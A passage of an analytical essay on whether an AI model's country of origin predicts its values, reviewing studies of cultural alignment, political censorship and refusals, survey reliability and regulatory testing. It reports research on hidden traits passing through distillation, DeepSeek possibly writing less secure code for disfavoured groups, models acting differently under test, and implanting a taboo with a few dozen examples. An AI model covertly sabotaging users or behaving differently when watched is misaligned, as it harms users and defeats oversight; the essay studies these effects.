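Here $a_i$ is the model's rescaled answer to question $i$, and $b_i$ is the person's. The result is 1 if the two have the same pattern of answers, 0 if the patterns are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose a model rates divorce one unit above its average, euthanasia at the average, and corporal punishment one unit below, which gives (1, 0, −1). A person who answers (0, 1, −1) agrees with the model about corporal punishment but finds euthanasia more justifiable than divorce, and the similarity between the two is 0.5.

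All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, a model's similarity to Chinese participants was on average 0.30 lower than its similarity to Americans. If origin mattered much, this gap would be much smaller for Chinese models, or even reversed. It was only 0.03 smaller, at about 0.285 for Chinese models and 0.315 for American ones. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the same comparison showed no effect of origin. The researchers compared Chinese participants with the answers that models gave in Chinese, which should have helped the Chinese models.

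The gap on the World Values Survey came largely from a few questions. Models and Americans both rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese participants did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did. A government that bought Chinese chatbots to get more conservative answers about family life would probably not get them.

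The study has a couple of weaknesses. Five models, three of them American, refused some of the World Values Survey questions every time, so the researchers had to leave them out of the main comparison. And on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people, so that questionnaire isn't much good at telling the two nationalities apart. The World Values Survey questions did tell them apart, which makes the result there more convincing. (Whether any survey measures a model's values is a separate problem.)

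In an older comparison that Haslett and colleagues discuss, Xuelin Liu and others reported in 2024 that two American models expressed individualist values and two Chinese models expressed collectivist ones, as many people would expect. But their only human reference group was thirty Chinese university students.

#### Imitating other countries

Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, tested whether five American and five Chinese models could imitate people from twenty countries. They told the models to answer a well-known 24-question survey of cultural values as an average person from each country, and gave the survey in twenty languages.

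The models gave fairly similar, middling answers for every country. This made them look good at imitating Indians, whose real answers are near the world average. To correct for this, the researchers divided the distance between a country's real answers and the world average by the distance between its real answers and the models' answers. A score of 2 means that the models' error is half the country's distance from the average, and a score below 1 means that the error is larger than that distance.

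The United States scored 1.99, far ahead of Germany, which came second with 1.13. China scored 0.87, Turkey 0.66 and Bangladesh 0.59. Chinese models were better at imitating Americans than at imitating Chinese people, and they imitated Americans better than the American models did. However, three of the five Chinese models were different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, so this result may partly reflect one company's models rather than Chinese models in general.

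Countries with more web content in their language tended to score higher, as did richer countries. Our imaginary country has little wealth and little web content in its language, so it could get a poor imitation of its own people from both American and Chinese suppliers.

#### Smaller models and a single question

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* compared three small models, from the United States, Poland and China, on one question from the World Values Survey: how important is God in your life? The models answered on behalf of 63 types of people, such as American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. None of the models did best on its home population. (Slovaks stood in for Poles, because the survey had no Polish data.)

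The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, did worst on Chinese respondents. Its answers were off by 0.436 on a 0-to-1 measure, or about 3.9 points on the ten-point scale. Just over half of them gave the lowest possible answer, but the model usually gave a 7 or 8 on their behalf.

This is good evidence that a Chinese model can misrepresent Chinese people, but weak evidence about Chinese models in general. Qwen3-4B was about a third the size of the other two. The American and Polish models also came closest to the Chinese population. The authors attribute this to Chinese answers bunching at one end of the scale, not to cultural understanding.

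#### German constitutional values

The best evidence that models hold the values of their home country comes from Germany. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had 39 models write in German on subjects that involve constitutional values, such as freedom and equality. Two programs then rated how favourable each text was towards the value.

A classifier trained for the purpose gave European models the highest median score on most values, followed by American and then Chinese models. A large language model used as a judge gave models from all three regions high scores on nearly every value. The clearest difference was on freedom, where the European median was 0.83 and the Chinese median 0.67. No model was clearly hostile to the constitution's values on average.

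Only five of the 39 models were Chinese, and the judge's and classifier's ratings often disagreed. Alibaba's Qwen3 30B had the third-highest score from the judge and the third-lowest from the classifier. Mistral Large 3, a French model, had the lowest score from the classifier. Dalerci and colleagues say that German institutions often choose models by country of origin because they lack better information. An institution that did so to find the model most favourable to the constitution could have chosen the one with the classifier's lowest score.

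### The language of the question

The language people use with a model often matters more than the company that built it. Haslett and colleagues estimated both effects on the World Values Survey questions. A model was 0.042 more similar to participants when it answered in their language, and 0.038 more similar when the researchers told it that it was a national of the participants' country. It was only 0.008 more similar when its maker came from that country. Even with the two larger effects, the models were still closer to Americans.

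Language had a much stronger effect in a 2026 audit of which country's institutions a model has in mind. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models sixty short prompts, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", without naming a country. A bilingual annotator then read all 2,520 answers and noted which country's laws and agencies each one described. With no further instructions, the shares were:

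| Models | English prompt: American institutions | English prompt: Chinese institutions | Chinese prompt: American institutions | Chinese prompt: Chinese institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four American | 29.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 42.9% |
| Three Chinese | 16.1% | 7.8% | 1.1% | 61.7% |

Most of the other answers compared several countries or stayed general. Chinese models described Chinese institutions more often than American models did in both languages, but the difference was never more than 19 points. Switching from English to Chinese had a larger effect, raising the share of answers that described Chinese institutions by 43 points for American models and 54 points for Chinese ones. When the researchers told the models to give only one answer, Chinese models answering in English assumed American institutions 81 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for American models.

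National heroes are closer to our founder's case. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven recent models from China, the United States and Europe about 21 disputed inventions in twelve languages. For example, many Russians credit Alexander Popov with inventing the radio, while most of the world credits Guglielmo Marconi. The models mentioned Popov in 85 per cent of their answers in Russian but in only about half of their answers in other languages. Across all the disputes, asking in the language of an inventor's country raised the odds that a model would name that inventor by about 80 per cent. The language made almost no difference for figures as famous as Newton and Bell, whom models named nearly every time.

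The founder of a small country is more like Popov than Newton. Citizens who ask about him in the national language will probably get an answer closer to the national account, even from a foreign model, while a student who asks in English may get a rather different one, even from a domestic model. A conduct rule could address this by requiring developers to test their chatbots in every language that many citizens use, but an origin rule would do nothing about it. Asking in the national language helps less in a country that shares its language with its neighbours, as most Spanish-speaking and Arabic-speaking countries do.

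Bladon (2026), in *It's the humans, not the data*, argues that geopolitical bias originates in post-training and that the language of the prompt amplifies it.

### Subjects that a government polices

Origin matters much more when the questions are about Chinese politics. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 such questions, usually a hundred times each. They took the subjects from events that China had censored on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When they asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, compared with between 0 and 2.8 per cent for the American models.

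Some of the Chinese models' other answers were false. One described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek's model gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models the researchers checked.

Pan and Xu tested whether Chinese models refuse more simply because they are less capable or because their developers are more cautious in general. They looked separately at thirty less sensitive questions, on subjects that people in China can discuss publicly, and found a much smaller difference between Chinese and American models. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but language affected refusals less than origin did, the reverse of what Haslett and colleagues found for moral attitudes.

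#### The same petition in Beijing and Washington

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a cleaner test on newer models. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and made three versions of each. The versions were identical except for the names of the cities and the government, which placed the activity in China, in a foreign democracy or in an invented place. The models refused this share of the requests, in English:

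| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Moonshot's Kimi gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in Canada, but when the petition was in China, it declined and pointed the user to official channels. General caution can't explain the difference, because the requests were otherwise the same.

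The Chinese models also refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the aim was to support the government. They refused 54 per cent of requests to organise pro-government activity, compared with 24 per cent of requests to state a pro-government opinion. Research on Chinese social media a decade earlier found that censors were similarly more concerned about collective action than about criticism.

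The effect of placing a request in China was much smaller when the researchers asked in Chinese, partly because models often avoided the request without openly refusing it. They did this in 23 per cent of political answers in Chinese, compared with 2 per cent in English.

Liu, Yu and colleagues also compared how often Chinese and American models refused harmful political requests, such as requests for help manipulating an election. After adjusting for how often the same models refused harmful requests unrelated to politics, the Chinese models seemed more reluctant about politics by 18 percentage points. This could easily have been chance, since labeling the models "Chinese" and "American" at random would have produced a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. The difference also disappeared when two permissive American models were left out. The evidence that Chinese models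 are especially reluctant about China is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they are especially reluctant about politics in general.

#### Opinions as well as refusals

Political differences go beyond refusals. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, found that Western and non-Western models judged prominent actors in geopolitical conflicts differently. The same model also gave different judgements in Chinese and English. The study has since appeared in a journal, and Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, summarises it as evidence that models take on the perspectives of companies as well as countries. If companies in the same country differ, a model's country of origin is only a rough guide even to its political opinions. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects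 of political alignment* reports that other studies have found Chinese models favouring China's leaders.

The US government reached a similar conclusion about DeepSeek in 2025, when the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that the company's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested them against. The department also promotes American AI, so it had a reason to publicise this result. However, independent researchers have found much the same.

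Some models treat claims critical of China much like any other political subject. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested nineteen models on fifty factually grounded claims of this kind, such as that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. Ten of the models complied with requests about these claims almost as often as with harmless requests, or more often. Claude Opus 5, an American model, complied with 83 per cent of the requests critical of China and 70 per cent of the harmless ones. The researchers found political censorship in the models of two Chinese companies.

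### Why origin matters for some subjects only

The simplest explanation is that developers everywhere use similar data and methods, then change their models' behaviour where a government requires it. Haslett and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of the text on the web is in English. They also suggest that some Chinese developers may have distilled American models, and that the usual training to make models harmless introduces liberal assumptions. China's official test does little to counteract these influences, because it covers national unity and the national image in detail but does not require developers to match Chinese opinion on divorce or corporal punishment.

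If this is right, origin mostly predicts the effect of the home country's conduct rules. Chinese models would differ from American ones about Tiananmen because China regulates what they write about it, not because Chinese engineers have passed on their outlook. Neither Pan and Xu nor Liu, Yu and colleagues can prove that regulation is the cause, since the countries differ in many other ways. Pan and Xu do offer a hint that it is, because the Chinese model that refused least, ChatGLM, was a version from before China's rules took effect in August 2023. But ChatGLM also came from academic research, which might explain its lower refusal rate just as well.

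For our imaginary country, then, origin is a useful warning about the hostile neighbour's models only if the neighbour's government polices what developers write about the founder. Otherwise, origin is probably a poor guide to how those models describe him. A developer in a third country whose government has no view on the founder has no particular reason to treat him well or badly. Officials would learn more from the neighbour's AI regulations than from a list of companies registered there.

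A domestic model trained mostly on foreign text may have the same attitudes as other models until an insult law gives its developer a reason to change them. The government would then be relying on a rule about what models do, rather than on where the model was made.

Several findings make the division between morality and politics less tidy:

- American models also refused more requests set in China than requests set elsewhere, though no Chinese regulator approves them.
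- Chinese companies differ a lot. Baichuan's model refused 60 per cent of Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese, and ChatGLM only 10 per cent.
- A government's influence can reach foreign models through their training data, as Waight, Yang and colleagues found for state media. Fortune (2026) points out that this doesn't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* reports evidence of censorship bias in every model it covers, and warns that people in the Chinese diaspora may be exposed to manipulation meant for a domestic audience.
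- Some subjects are both moral and political. Freedom, the value with the clearest regional difference in the German benchmark, is one of them.

Governments also police different things. China's list is mostly about the state, but Russia restricts favourable portrayals of homosexuality, and its new AI law refers to traditional spiritual and moral values. If policing is why models differ, Russian models might differ from American ones on the family questions where Chinese models did not.

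### Which models researchers have tested

AI models change quickly, and most studies of their values cover models that companies have since replaced. These are the main comparisons, with some of the newest models in each:

| Study | Subject | Models by origin | Newer models included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sukiennik and colleagues | Cultural values | 5 American, 5 Chinese | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2.5, Qwen 2.5 |
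| Haslett and colleagues | Moral attitudes | 10 American, 10 Chinese | Claude Opus 4, Kimi K2, Qwen3 |
| *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* | Importance of God | 1 American, 1 Polish, 1 Chinese | Gemma 3, Bielik v3, Qwen3-4B |
| Dalerci and colleagues | German constitutional values | 18 American, 16 European, 5 Chinese | GPT-OSS, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 |
| Wang and Suresh | Assumed institutions | 4 American, 3 Chinese | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3.5 |
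| Guey and colleagues | Disputed inventions | 5 American, 5 Chinese, 1 European | GPT-5.3, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Pan and Xu | Chinese politics | 5 American, 4 Chinese | GPT-4o, DeepSeek |
| Liu, Yu and colleagues | Political requests | 5 American, 5 Chinese | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Kimi K2.6 |

Evidence on political subjects is more current than evidence on moral and cultural attitudes. Pan and Xu wrote their questions in June 2023, and seven of their nine models date from that year, but Liu, Yu and colleagues found a strong effect in models from 2026. The two larger studies of moral and cultural attitudes include no models newer than 2025. Chinese models could have moved closer to Chinese opinion since then, especially if their developers now rely less on English text or on American models' outputs. The newer studies of institutions and inventions show no sign of such a change,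 but they didn't cover morality.

These studies also compare few countries, which is a bigger gap. Nearly all the models are American or Chinese, and the European ones are mostly in the German benchmark. Sukiennik and colleagues had models imitate Turkey, Russia and South Korea but tested no models made there. None of the studies in the table reports results for GigaChat, so they don't test Mishustin's claim that it understands good and evil differently from ChatGPT.

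## Whether tests of conduct can reveal a model's values

Much of the evidence on whether Chinese and American models differ in their moral outlook comes from questionnaires written for people. A regulator enforcing a conduct rule also relies on questioning models. If a model's answers depend on small details of wording, or differ from what it writes when a citizen wants help with a speech, the regulator could approve a chatbot that regularly breaks the rule. Supporters of provenance rules would then have a good reason to look at the model's history as well.

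### Unstable answers

Many models change their answers to a survey question when the options are listed in reverse order, while most people don't. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models standard psychological tests of sexism, racism and morality. When they reversed the order of the options, one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, kept only 19 per cent of its answers on the sexism test. Rephrasing the questions had less effect, and most models were then about as consistent as people.

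In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compared this instability with the differences between countries. They asked five leading models questions from international opinion polls, and changed only the order of the options or whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also re-examined a finding that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. The original researchers had made the model choose between two groups of people. When Khan and colleagues added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

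Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured the problem with a noise-to-signal ratio. For each model and question, they calculated

$\text{NSR}=\dfrac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$

Here $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is how much the answer varies when researchers repeat the same prompt, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is how much it varies across thirty versions of the instructions, and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is how much the average answer varies between models. If the ratio is above 1, as it was in 49 of 117 cases, the noise is larger than the differences the researchers want to study. Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its usual answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on a well-known map of the world's cultures,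 a shift comparable to the distance between some countries. That was the extreme case, and another model hardly moved.

Two of the twelve models could not be placed on the map because they refused to answer some of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B refused questions about homosexuality and abortion under any wording, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused to answer about national pride. Cultures differ a great deal on these subjects, so a survey may fail to give a result where a government most wants one.

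The broad pattern was more robust. The ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place, including those from China, all landed in the self-expression half of the map. Models therefore probably lean towards Western answers, at least when people question them in English. The much smaller difference that Haslett and colleagues measured between Chinese and American models is less certain, because different wording might have hidden or enlarged it.

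### Survey answers and ordinary use

Even if a model answers a questionnaire consistently, its answers may not predict well what it writes elsewhere. Jung and colleagues tested this by giving the same models practical tasks. To measure sexism, they asked for reference letters for men and women and counted stereotyped words. To measure racism, they asked where in an American city a white or a Black person should rent a home, and compared the neighbourhoods. Models with lower sexism or racism scores on the questionnaires tended to show more bias in these tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but repeatedly praised women's warmth in their letters. The study used only one task for each trait, and counting words is a rough measure of sexism. Still, the results differ from those for people, whose answers to such questionnaires do predict their behaviour to some extent.

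In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) used 104 real, everyday requests for advice and opinions, each with five possible replies that earlier researchers had matched to the values people associated with them. They calculated how likely each of eight models was to write each reply, and ranked the model's values accordingly. Two questionnaires about values gave rankings similar to each other, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between either questionnaire's rankings and those based on the replies was only about 0.3.

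This is probably because questionnaire items make it obvious what they measure. A model can identify a question about tradition or kindness and give the socially approved answer, whereas a request for help with a difficult neighbour gives fewer clues about what is being measured. When Song and colleagues rewrote the items to hide their purpose, the models' answers became less consistent. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) warns more generally that a model may support a value in a survey and still contradict it in other text.

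A similar gap appears in tests of etiquette. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) contains 9,261 situations based on the customs of 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the host should put it aside to open later. Three models picked the local custom 76 to 87 per cent of the time when choosing between two options, but followed it only 58 to 75 per cent of the time when giving advice in their own words. A government that tested etiquette by multiple choice would overestimate how often a chatbot's advice follows local custom.

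These findings are a bigger problem for a government that wants to certify a model's values than for one that wants to ban certain outputs. Officials enforcing the founder law need to know only whether a chatbot writes insults about the founder, not whether it has a consistent attitude to the founder. They can test it with the requests citizens make, such as for a school essay, a joke or a toast for the national holiday. China's standard works roughly like this, since testers grade text the model has written. Russia's government has a harder job because it has to decide whether a model conforms to "traditional values", and a questionnaire would be an easy but unreliable way to do so.

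### How many questions are enough

Even realistic questions can cover only a tiny part of what people will ask. Under China's standard, a model that fails only the 50 questions about one value in a bank of 2,000 can expect to score 97.5 per cent. A random sample of 1,000 questions would usually contain about 25 of the 50, which gives a score between roughly 96.8 and 98.2 per cent. Even if the sample contained all 50, the model would score 95 per cent and pass. A larger bank could make the failure harder to detect. If a developer wrote 10,000 questions and only 50 concerned the founder, a sample of 1,000 would contain about five of them.

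Our imaginary country could avoid this by testing questions about the founder separately. Suppose officials put 2,000 such questions to a chatbot, chosen at random from the kinds citizens ask, and find no insults. If the chatbot's true failure rate is $p$, and the answers are independent, the chance of this clean result is $(1-p)^{2000}$. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

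$(1-p)^{2000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/2000}\approx 0.0015$

So the chatbot could still insult the founder in up to 0.15 per cent of its answers to such questions. If citizens asked a million a day, that would be up to 1,500 insults a day. The true number might well be zero, but the test can't show that.

More testing helps, but slowly. The upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean answers, so officials would need about three million clean answers to show that the rate was below one in a million. Only software could grade so many, and a program that wrongly flagged one answer in a thousand would raise 3,000 false alarms. The questions also have to be independent, because officials learn much less from fifty rewordings of one question than from fifty different questions. Even then, they can learn little from a random sample of ordinary questions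 about how the chatbot would respond to a student who spends an evening trying to trick it into mocking the founder.

In a trade dispute, this calculation would help a government defend a ban on foreign models on the grounds that tests miss too much. Because tests miss just as much in domestic chatbots, the government would also have to explain why it keeps those on sale after the same inconclusive test, which would require other evidence that they are safer.

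### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The best experimental argument for looking at a model's history comes from research on distillation. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pick up a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs seem unrelated to the trait. *Nature* published the research in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

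In the main experiment, the researchers made a "teacher" by telling a model to love owls, and had it continue lists of numbers such as 285, 574, 384. They discarded any output that did not fit a strict numerical format, to keep out any mention of owls. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the "student", on the remaining lists, and asked it about its favourite animal. They repeated this with other animals and with trees. The students named the teacher's favourite more than 60 per cent of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). When the teacher had no favourite, the figure was 12 per cent.

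More worrying traits spread in the same way. Students of a teacher that gave harmful answers began to give them too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or worked through mathematics problems. The researchers could not find signs of the traits by reading the data, and AI classifiers could not detect them reliably.

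van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with politicians, which brings it closer to the founder. A Qwen student whose teacher loved Donald Trump named him in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for a student of an ordinary teacher. Preferences for politicians generally spread more strongly than preferences for animals. But the effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, a French model, and the researchers don't know why.

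#### Why the base model matters

The effect depends on the teacher and student having the same base model, or ones that behave very similarly. Number lists from GPT-4.1 nano changed other copies of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, another open model.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. In a simplified version, the student starts with parameters $\theta$, and the teacher's parameters are $\theta+\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small change that includes the trait. On any prompt, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by approximately $J\delta$, where $J$ describes how the outputs respond to each parameter. One small step of training the student to copy the teacher changes the student's parameters by about $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$, where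 $\eta$ is a small positive number. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, we multiply it by $\delta$:

$\delta^{\top}(\eta J^{\top}J\delta)=\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^{2}\ge 0$

The result can't be negative, so copying the teacher never moves the student away from it, even if the prompts concern only numbers. If the two models start from unrelated parameters, there is no small $\delta$ between them and the argument fails. The theorem covers a single small step, so it doesn't predict how strong the effect will be after full training.

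#### What a tester would miss

The researchers conclude that safety evaluations may need to examine the origins of models and their training data as well as the models' behaviour. This is reasonable, but their experiments are a stronger argument against relying on inspections of training data than against testing models. Inspecting the number lists did not reveal the trait, but a tester could find it almost immediately by asking the student model about its favourite animal.

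Testers have difficulty knowing what to ask. Nobody would think to check whether a model trained on number lists despised the founder unless they knew that its teacher did. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

It isn't clear how far the results extend to subtler values. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that a favourite animal is a simple trait. Better tools may also make the problem easier to manage. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that can identify and prevent this kind of transfer, at least for preferences about animals, without making the student worse at its task.

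### Behaviour that appears only in some contexts

A model can also pass a test because the test omits the subject that changes its behaviour. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, describes a possible case in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). It gave DeepSeek-R1 fifty programming tasks and varied only a phrase about who the code was for, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". The phrase had no bearing on the task, so it should not have affected the quality of the code.

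The researchers ran every task five times with each of 121 versions of the phrase, including a blank one and some that named American companies. They used the downloaded weights so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. Another model graded the code, and its judgements matched a person's on 91 per cent of the 85 answers they checked.

Without any added phrase, 19 per cent of DeepSeek's answers contained vulnerable code. A Western open model had a similar rate of 16 per cent, according to Lawfare. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, DeepSeek's rate rose to 27.2 per cent. This is a rise of about eight percentage points, or, as CrowdStrike puts it, almost 50 per cent of the original rate. With so many phrases tested, a few large differences could arise by chance. The pattern across related phrases is more persuasive, since mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs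 and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, all led to significantly less secure code. However, CrowdStrike gives the Western models' rates only without the added phrases, so it is hard to say how unusual DeepSeek's behaviour was.

There are several possible explanations:

- DeepSeek may have trained the model to follow China's rules on political content, and the model may have learned to associate these groups with bad things in general. CrowdStrike finds this plausible and thinks deliberate training to write insecure code unlikely.
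- The model may be sabotaging these groups on purpose, a possibility that TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* mentions.
- The training data may contain less good code from places like Tibet, as The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet and Taiwan queries* suggests.

The third explanation doesn't fit Falun Gong very well, since the movement has its headquarters in the United States. Earlier results in Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* give the first some support. Code for Islamic State was flawed 42.1 per cent of the time, and text from almost any country would associate that group with bad things. But China bans Islamic State too, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

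CrowdStrike found the same pattern, often in a stronger form, in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. Starting from an American model therefore did not prevent the behaviour. The smaller model probably learned it from the content of R1's answers. Subliminal learning is an unlikely cause because the two models had different bases.

#### The host and the user

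The same model can behave differently depending on who runs it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 with 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China and found that its answers differed markedly from those of a group of mostly Western models. The version hosted by Amazon's cloud service showed no such difference. On sensitive American subjects, both versions answered much like the other models. A regulator therefore has to test the service that citizens use, since results for the same model hosted elsewhere may not apply.

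Users can change a model's behaviour too. Arif and colleagues added a false statement about the local custom to each prompt, for example that Indonesians open presents immediately. The share of free answers that followed the real custom fell to between 16 and 43 per cent. When the researchers blocked the parts of two models that processed the false statement, correct answers returned to nearly their original level. The models still contained the right information, but the user's claim had overridden it. A test of outputs alone could not have shown whether the models lacked the information.

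A chatbot might similarly give a respectful account of the founder when officials ask a plain question, and a hostile one when a student pastes in a page from the neighbour's schoolbook. Officials can test for this by including such pages in their prompts, but they can't anticipate every document people will use.

### Keeping records and watching the service

These hidden and conditional traits are a reason to record a model's lineage, but not to judge the model by its developer's nationality. If a record of the base model, teacher models and main training data showed that a domestic product had learned from DeepSeek-R1, officials could repeat CrowdStrike's tests on the product before a ministry used it to write software. After BSE, Britain similarly introduced cattle passports that recorded where each animal was born and had lived.

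Officials can use a lineage record to decide which models to examine, but a model with a suspect ancestor may be harmless, because traits don't always spread and later training can change them. Excluding every descendant of a suspect model would therefore remove some good products. Requiring a few extra tests would be much less burdensome.

Officials can also keep testing a model after its release. According to CSET's translation, China's standard already requires companies to accept complaints, inspect their models regularly for backdoors, and reassess them after important updates. Continued monitoring can catch failures that are too rare to show up in a test before release. If a chatbot insulted the founder in 0.15 per cent of its million daily answers, a company that checked a random 1 per cent of them would expect to find about 15 insults on the first day.

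This works only for a hosted service, since nobody can monitor a copy of an open-weight model on a student's laptop. It also requires somebody to read citizens' conversations, which some people would mind more than an occasional insult to the founder. Complaints reveal only what users notice. A citizen can recognise an insult and report it the same day, but a company in Tibet may not discover a flaw in its software until somebody has used it to break in.

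## Whether further training can give a foreign model local values

Suppose the regulator's tests find that a popular American chatbot often mocks the country's founder. A conduct rule would require the developer to fix the chatbot or leave the market, which assumes that someone can fix it. Supporters of provenance rules may doubt this, because the model learned most of what it knows from foreign text before anyone thought about adapting it to the country.

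The difficulty of the repair depends on what the law requires. Training the chatbot to stop writing insults is easiest, since it could do that while knowing almost nothing about the founder. Teaching it local norms is harder, for example that people stand when a speaker names the founder at a school ceremony. Getting it to apply those norms in situations its training did not cover is harder still. If a teacher asked for jokes for a play on the national holiday, such a chatbot would leave the founder out of them without being told to.

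The founder law requires only that models stop insulting the founder. China's test requires a little more, because refusing some questions about Chinese history and answering others takes some knowledge of the subject. Russia's demand that models conform to traditional values seems to require them to apply those values to whatever people ask.

### Five ways to adapt a model

Developers can adapt a finished model in several ways, from giving it instructions that leave its parameters unchanged to training that changes them a lot.

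| Method | What changes | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The instructions before each conversation | Control of the service, or a customer's right to add instructions | Writing a few sentences |
| Output filter | What the user sees | Control of the service | Running a second program on every answer |
| Fine-tuning on local examples | The parameters, or a small addition to them | The weights, or the developer's help | Dozens to thousands of examples; minutes on one GPU for a small model |
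| Preference training | The parameters | The weights, or the developer's help | Thousands of pairs of better and worse answers |
| Continued pre-training | The parameters, usually more broadly | The weights | Billions of words of text; days on dozens of GPUs |

### Instructions and filters

An instruction in the system prompt may be enough for a narrow prohibition, but it is less effective against views the model has already learned. Liu and colleagues trained versions of Meta's Llama on survey answers typical of Democrats, of Republicans or of both equally, and then trained them further. They then told each version to ignore earlier instructions and choose the other party's answer. This reversed between 10 and 58 per cent of the answers it was meant to reverse when the first round of training had left the model neutral, but at most 14 per cent when that round had given the model a clear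 preference.

Telling a model to answer as a citizen of a particular country has a similar limit. According to research reviewed in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, doing so brought later GPT models closer to public opinion in 71 to 81 per cent of countries but did not remove their Western lean.

A filter can restrict a model's answers even if the model hardly changes. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) asked QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, 10,030 questions on subjects sensitive in China. The downloaded model clearly refused only 13. The same model was much stricter on Alibaba's own website, so the company had probably added another layer of control there.

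### Training a taboo into a model

Naseh and colleagues also tested how many examples it takes to teach a model a new taboo. They trained a small Qwen model on reasoning exercises, to which they added some questions about Taiwan with DeepSeek-R1's censored answers, most of which recited Beijing's position. They then asked the model 200 other questions about Taiwan.

With thirty added examples, the model gave censored answers to 95.5 per cent of the 200 questions. With ten, it did so for 82 per cent, or 98.5 per cent when all ten examples used the same refusal. Its scores in mathematics and science barely changed. Qwen is Chinese, so it may have picked up this taboo more easily than a foreign model would, but a ministry official could still write thirty examples about the founder in an afternoon.

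As the researchers added examples about Taiwan, the model also censored more answers on other sensitive Chinese subjects, and it more often skipped its usual reasoning when answering science questions. A chatbot trained to protect the founder might therefore stop discussing the founder's land reform, or the current president. Testing the model on a bank of questions it must answer, like the one in China's standard, would reveal some of these problems.

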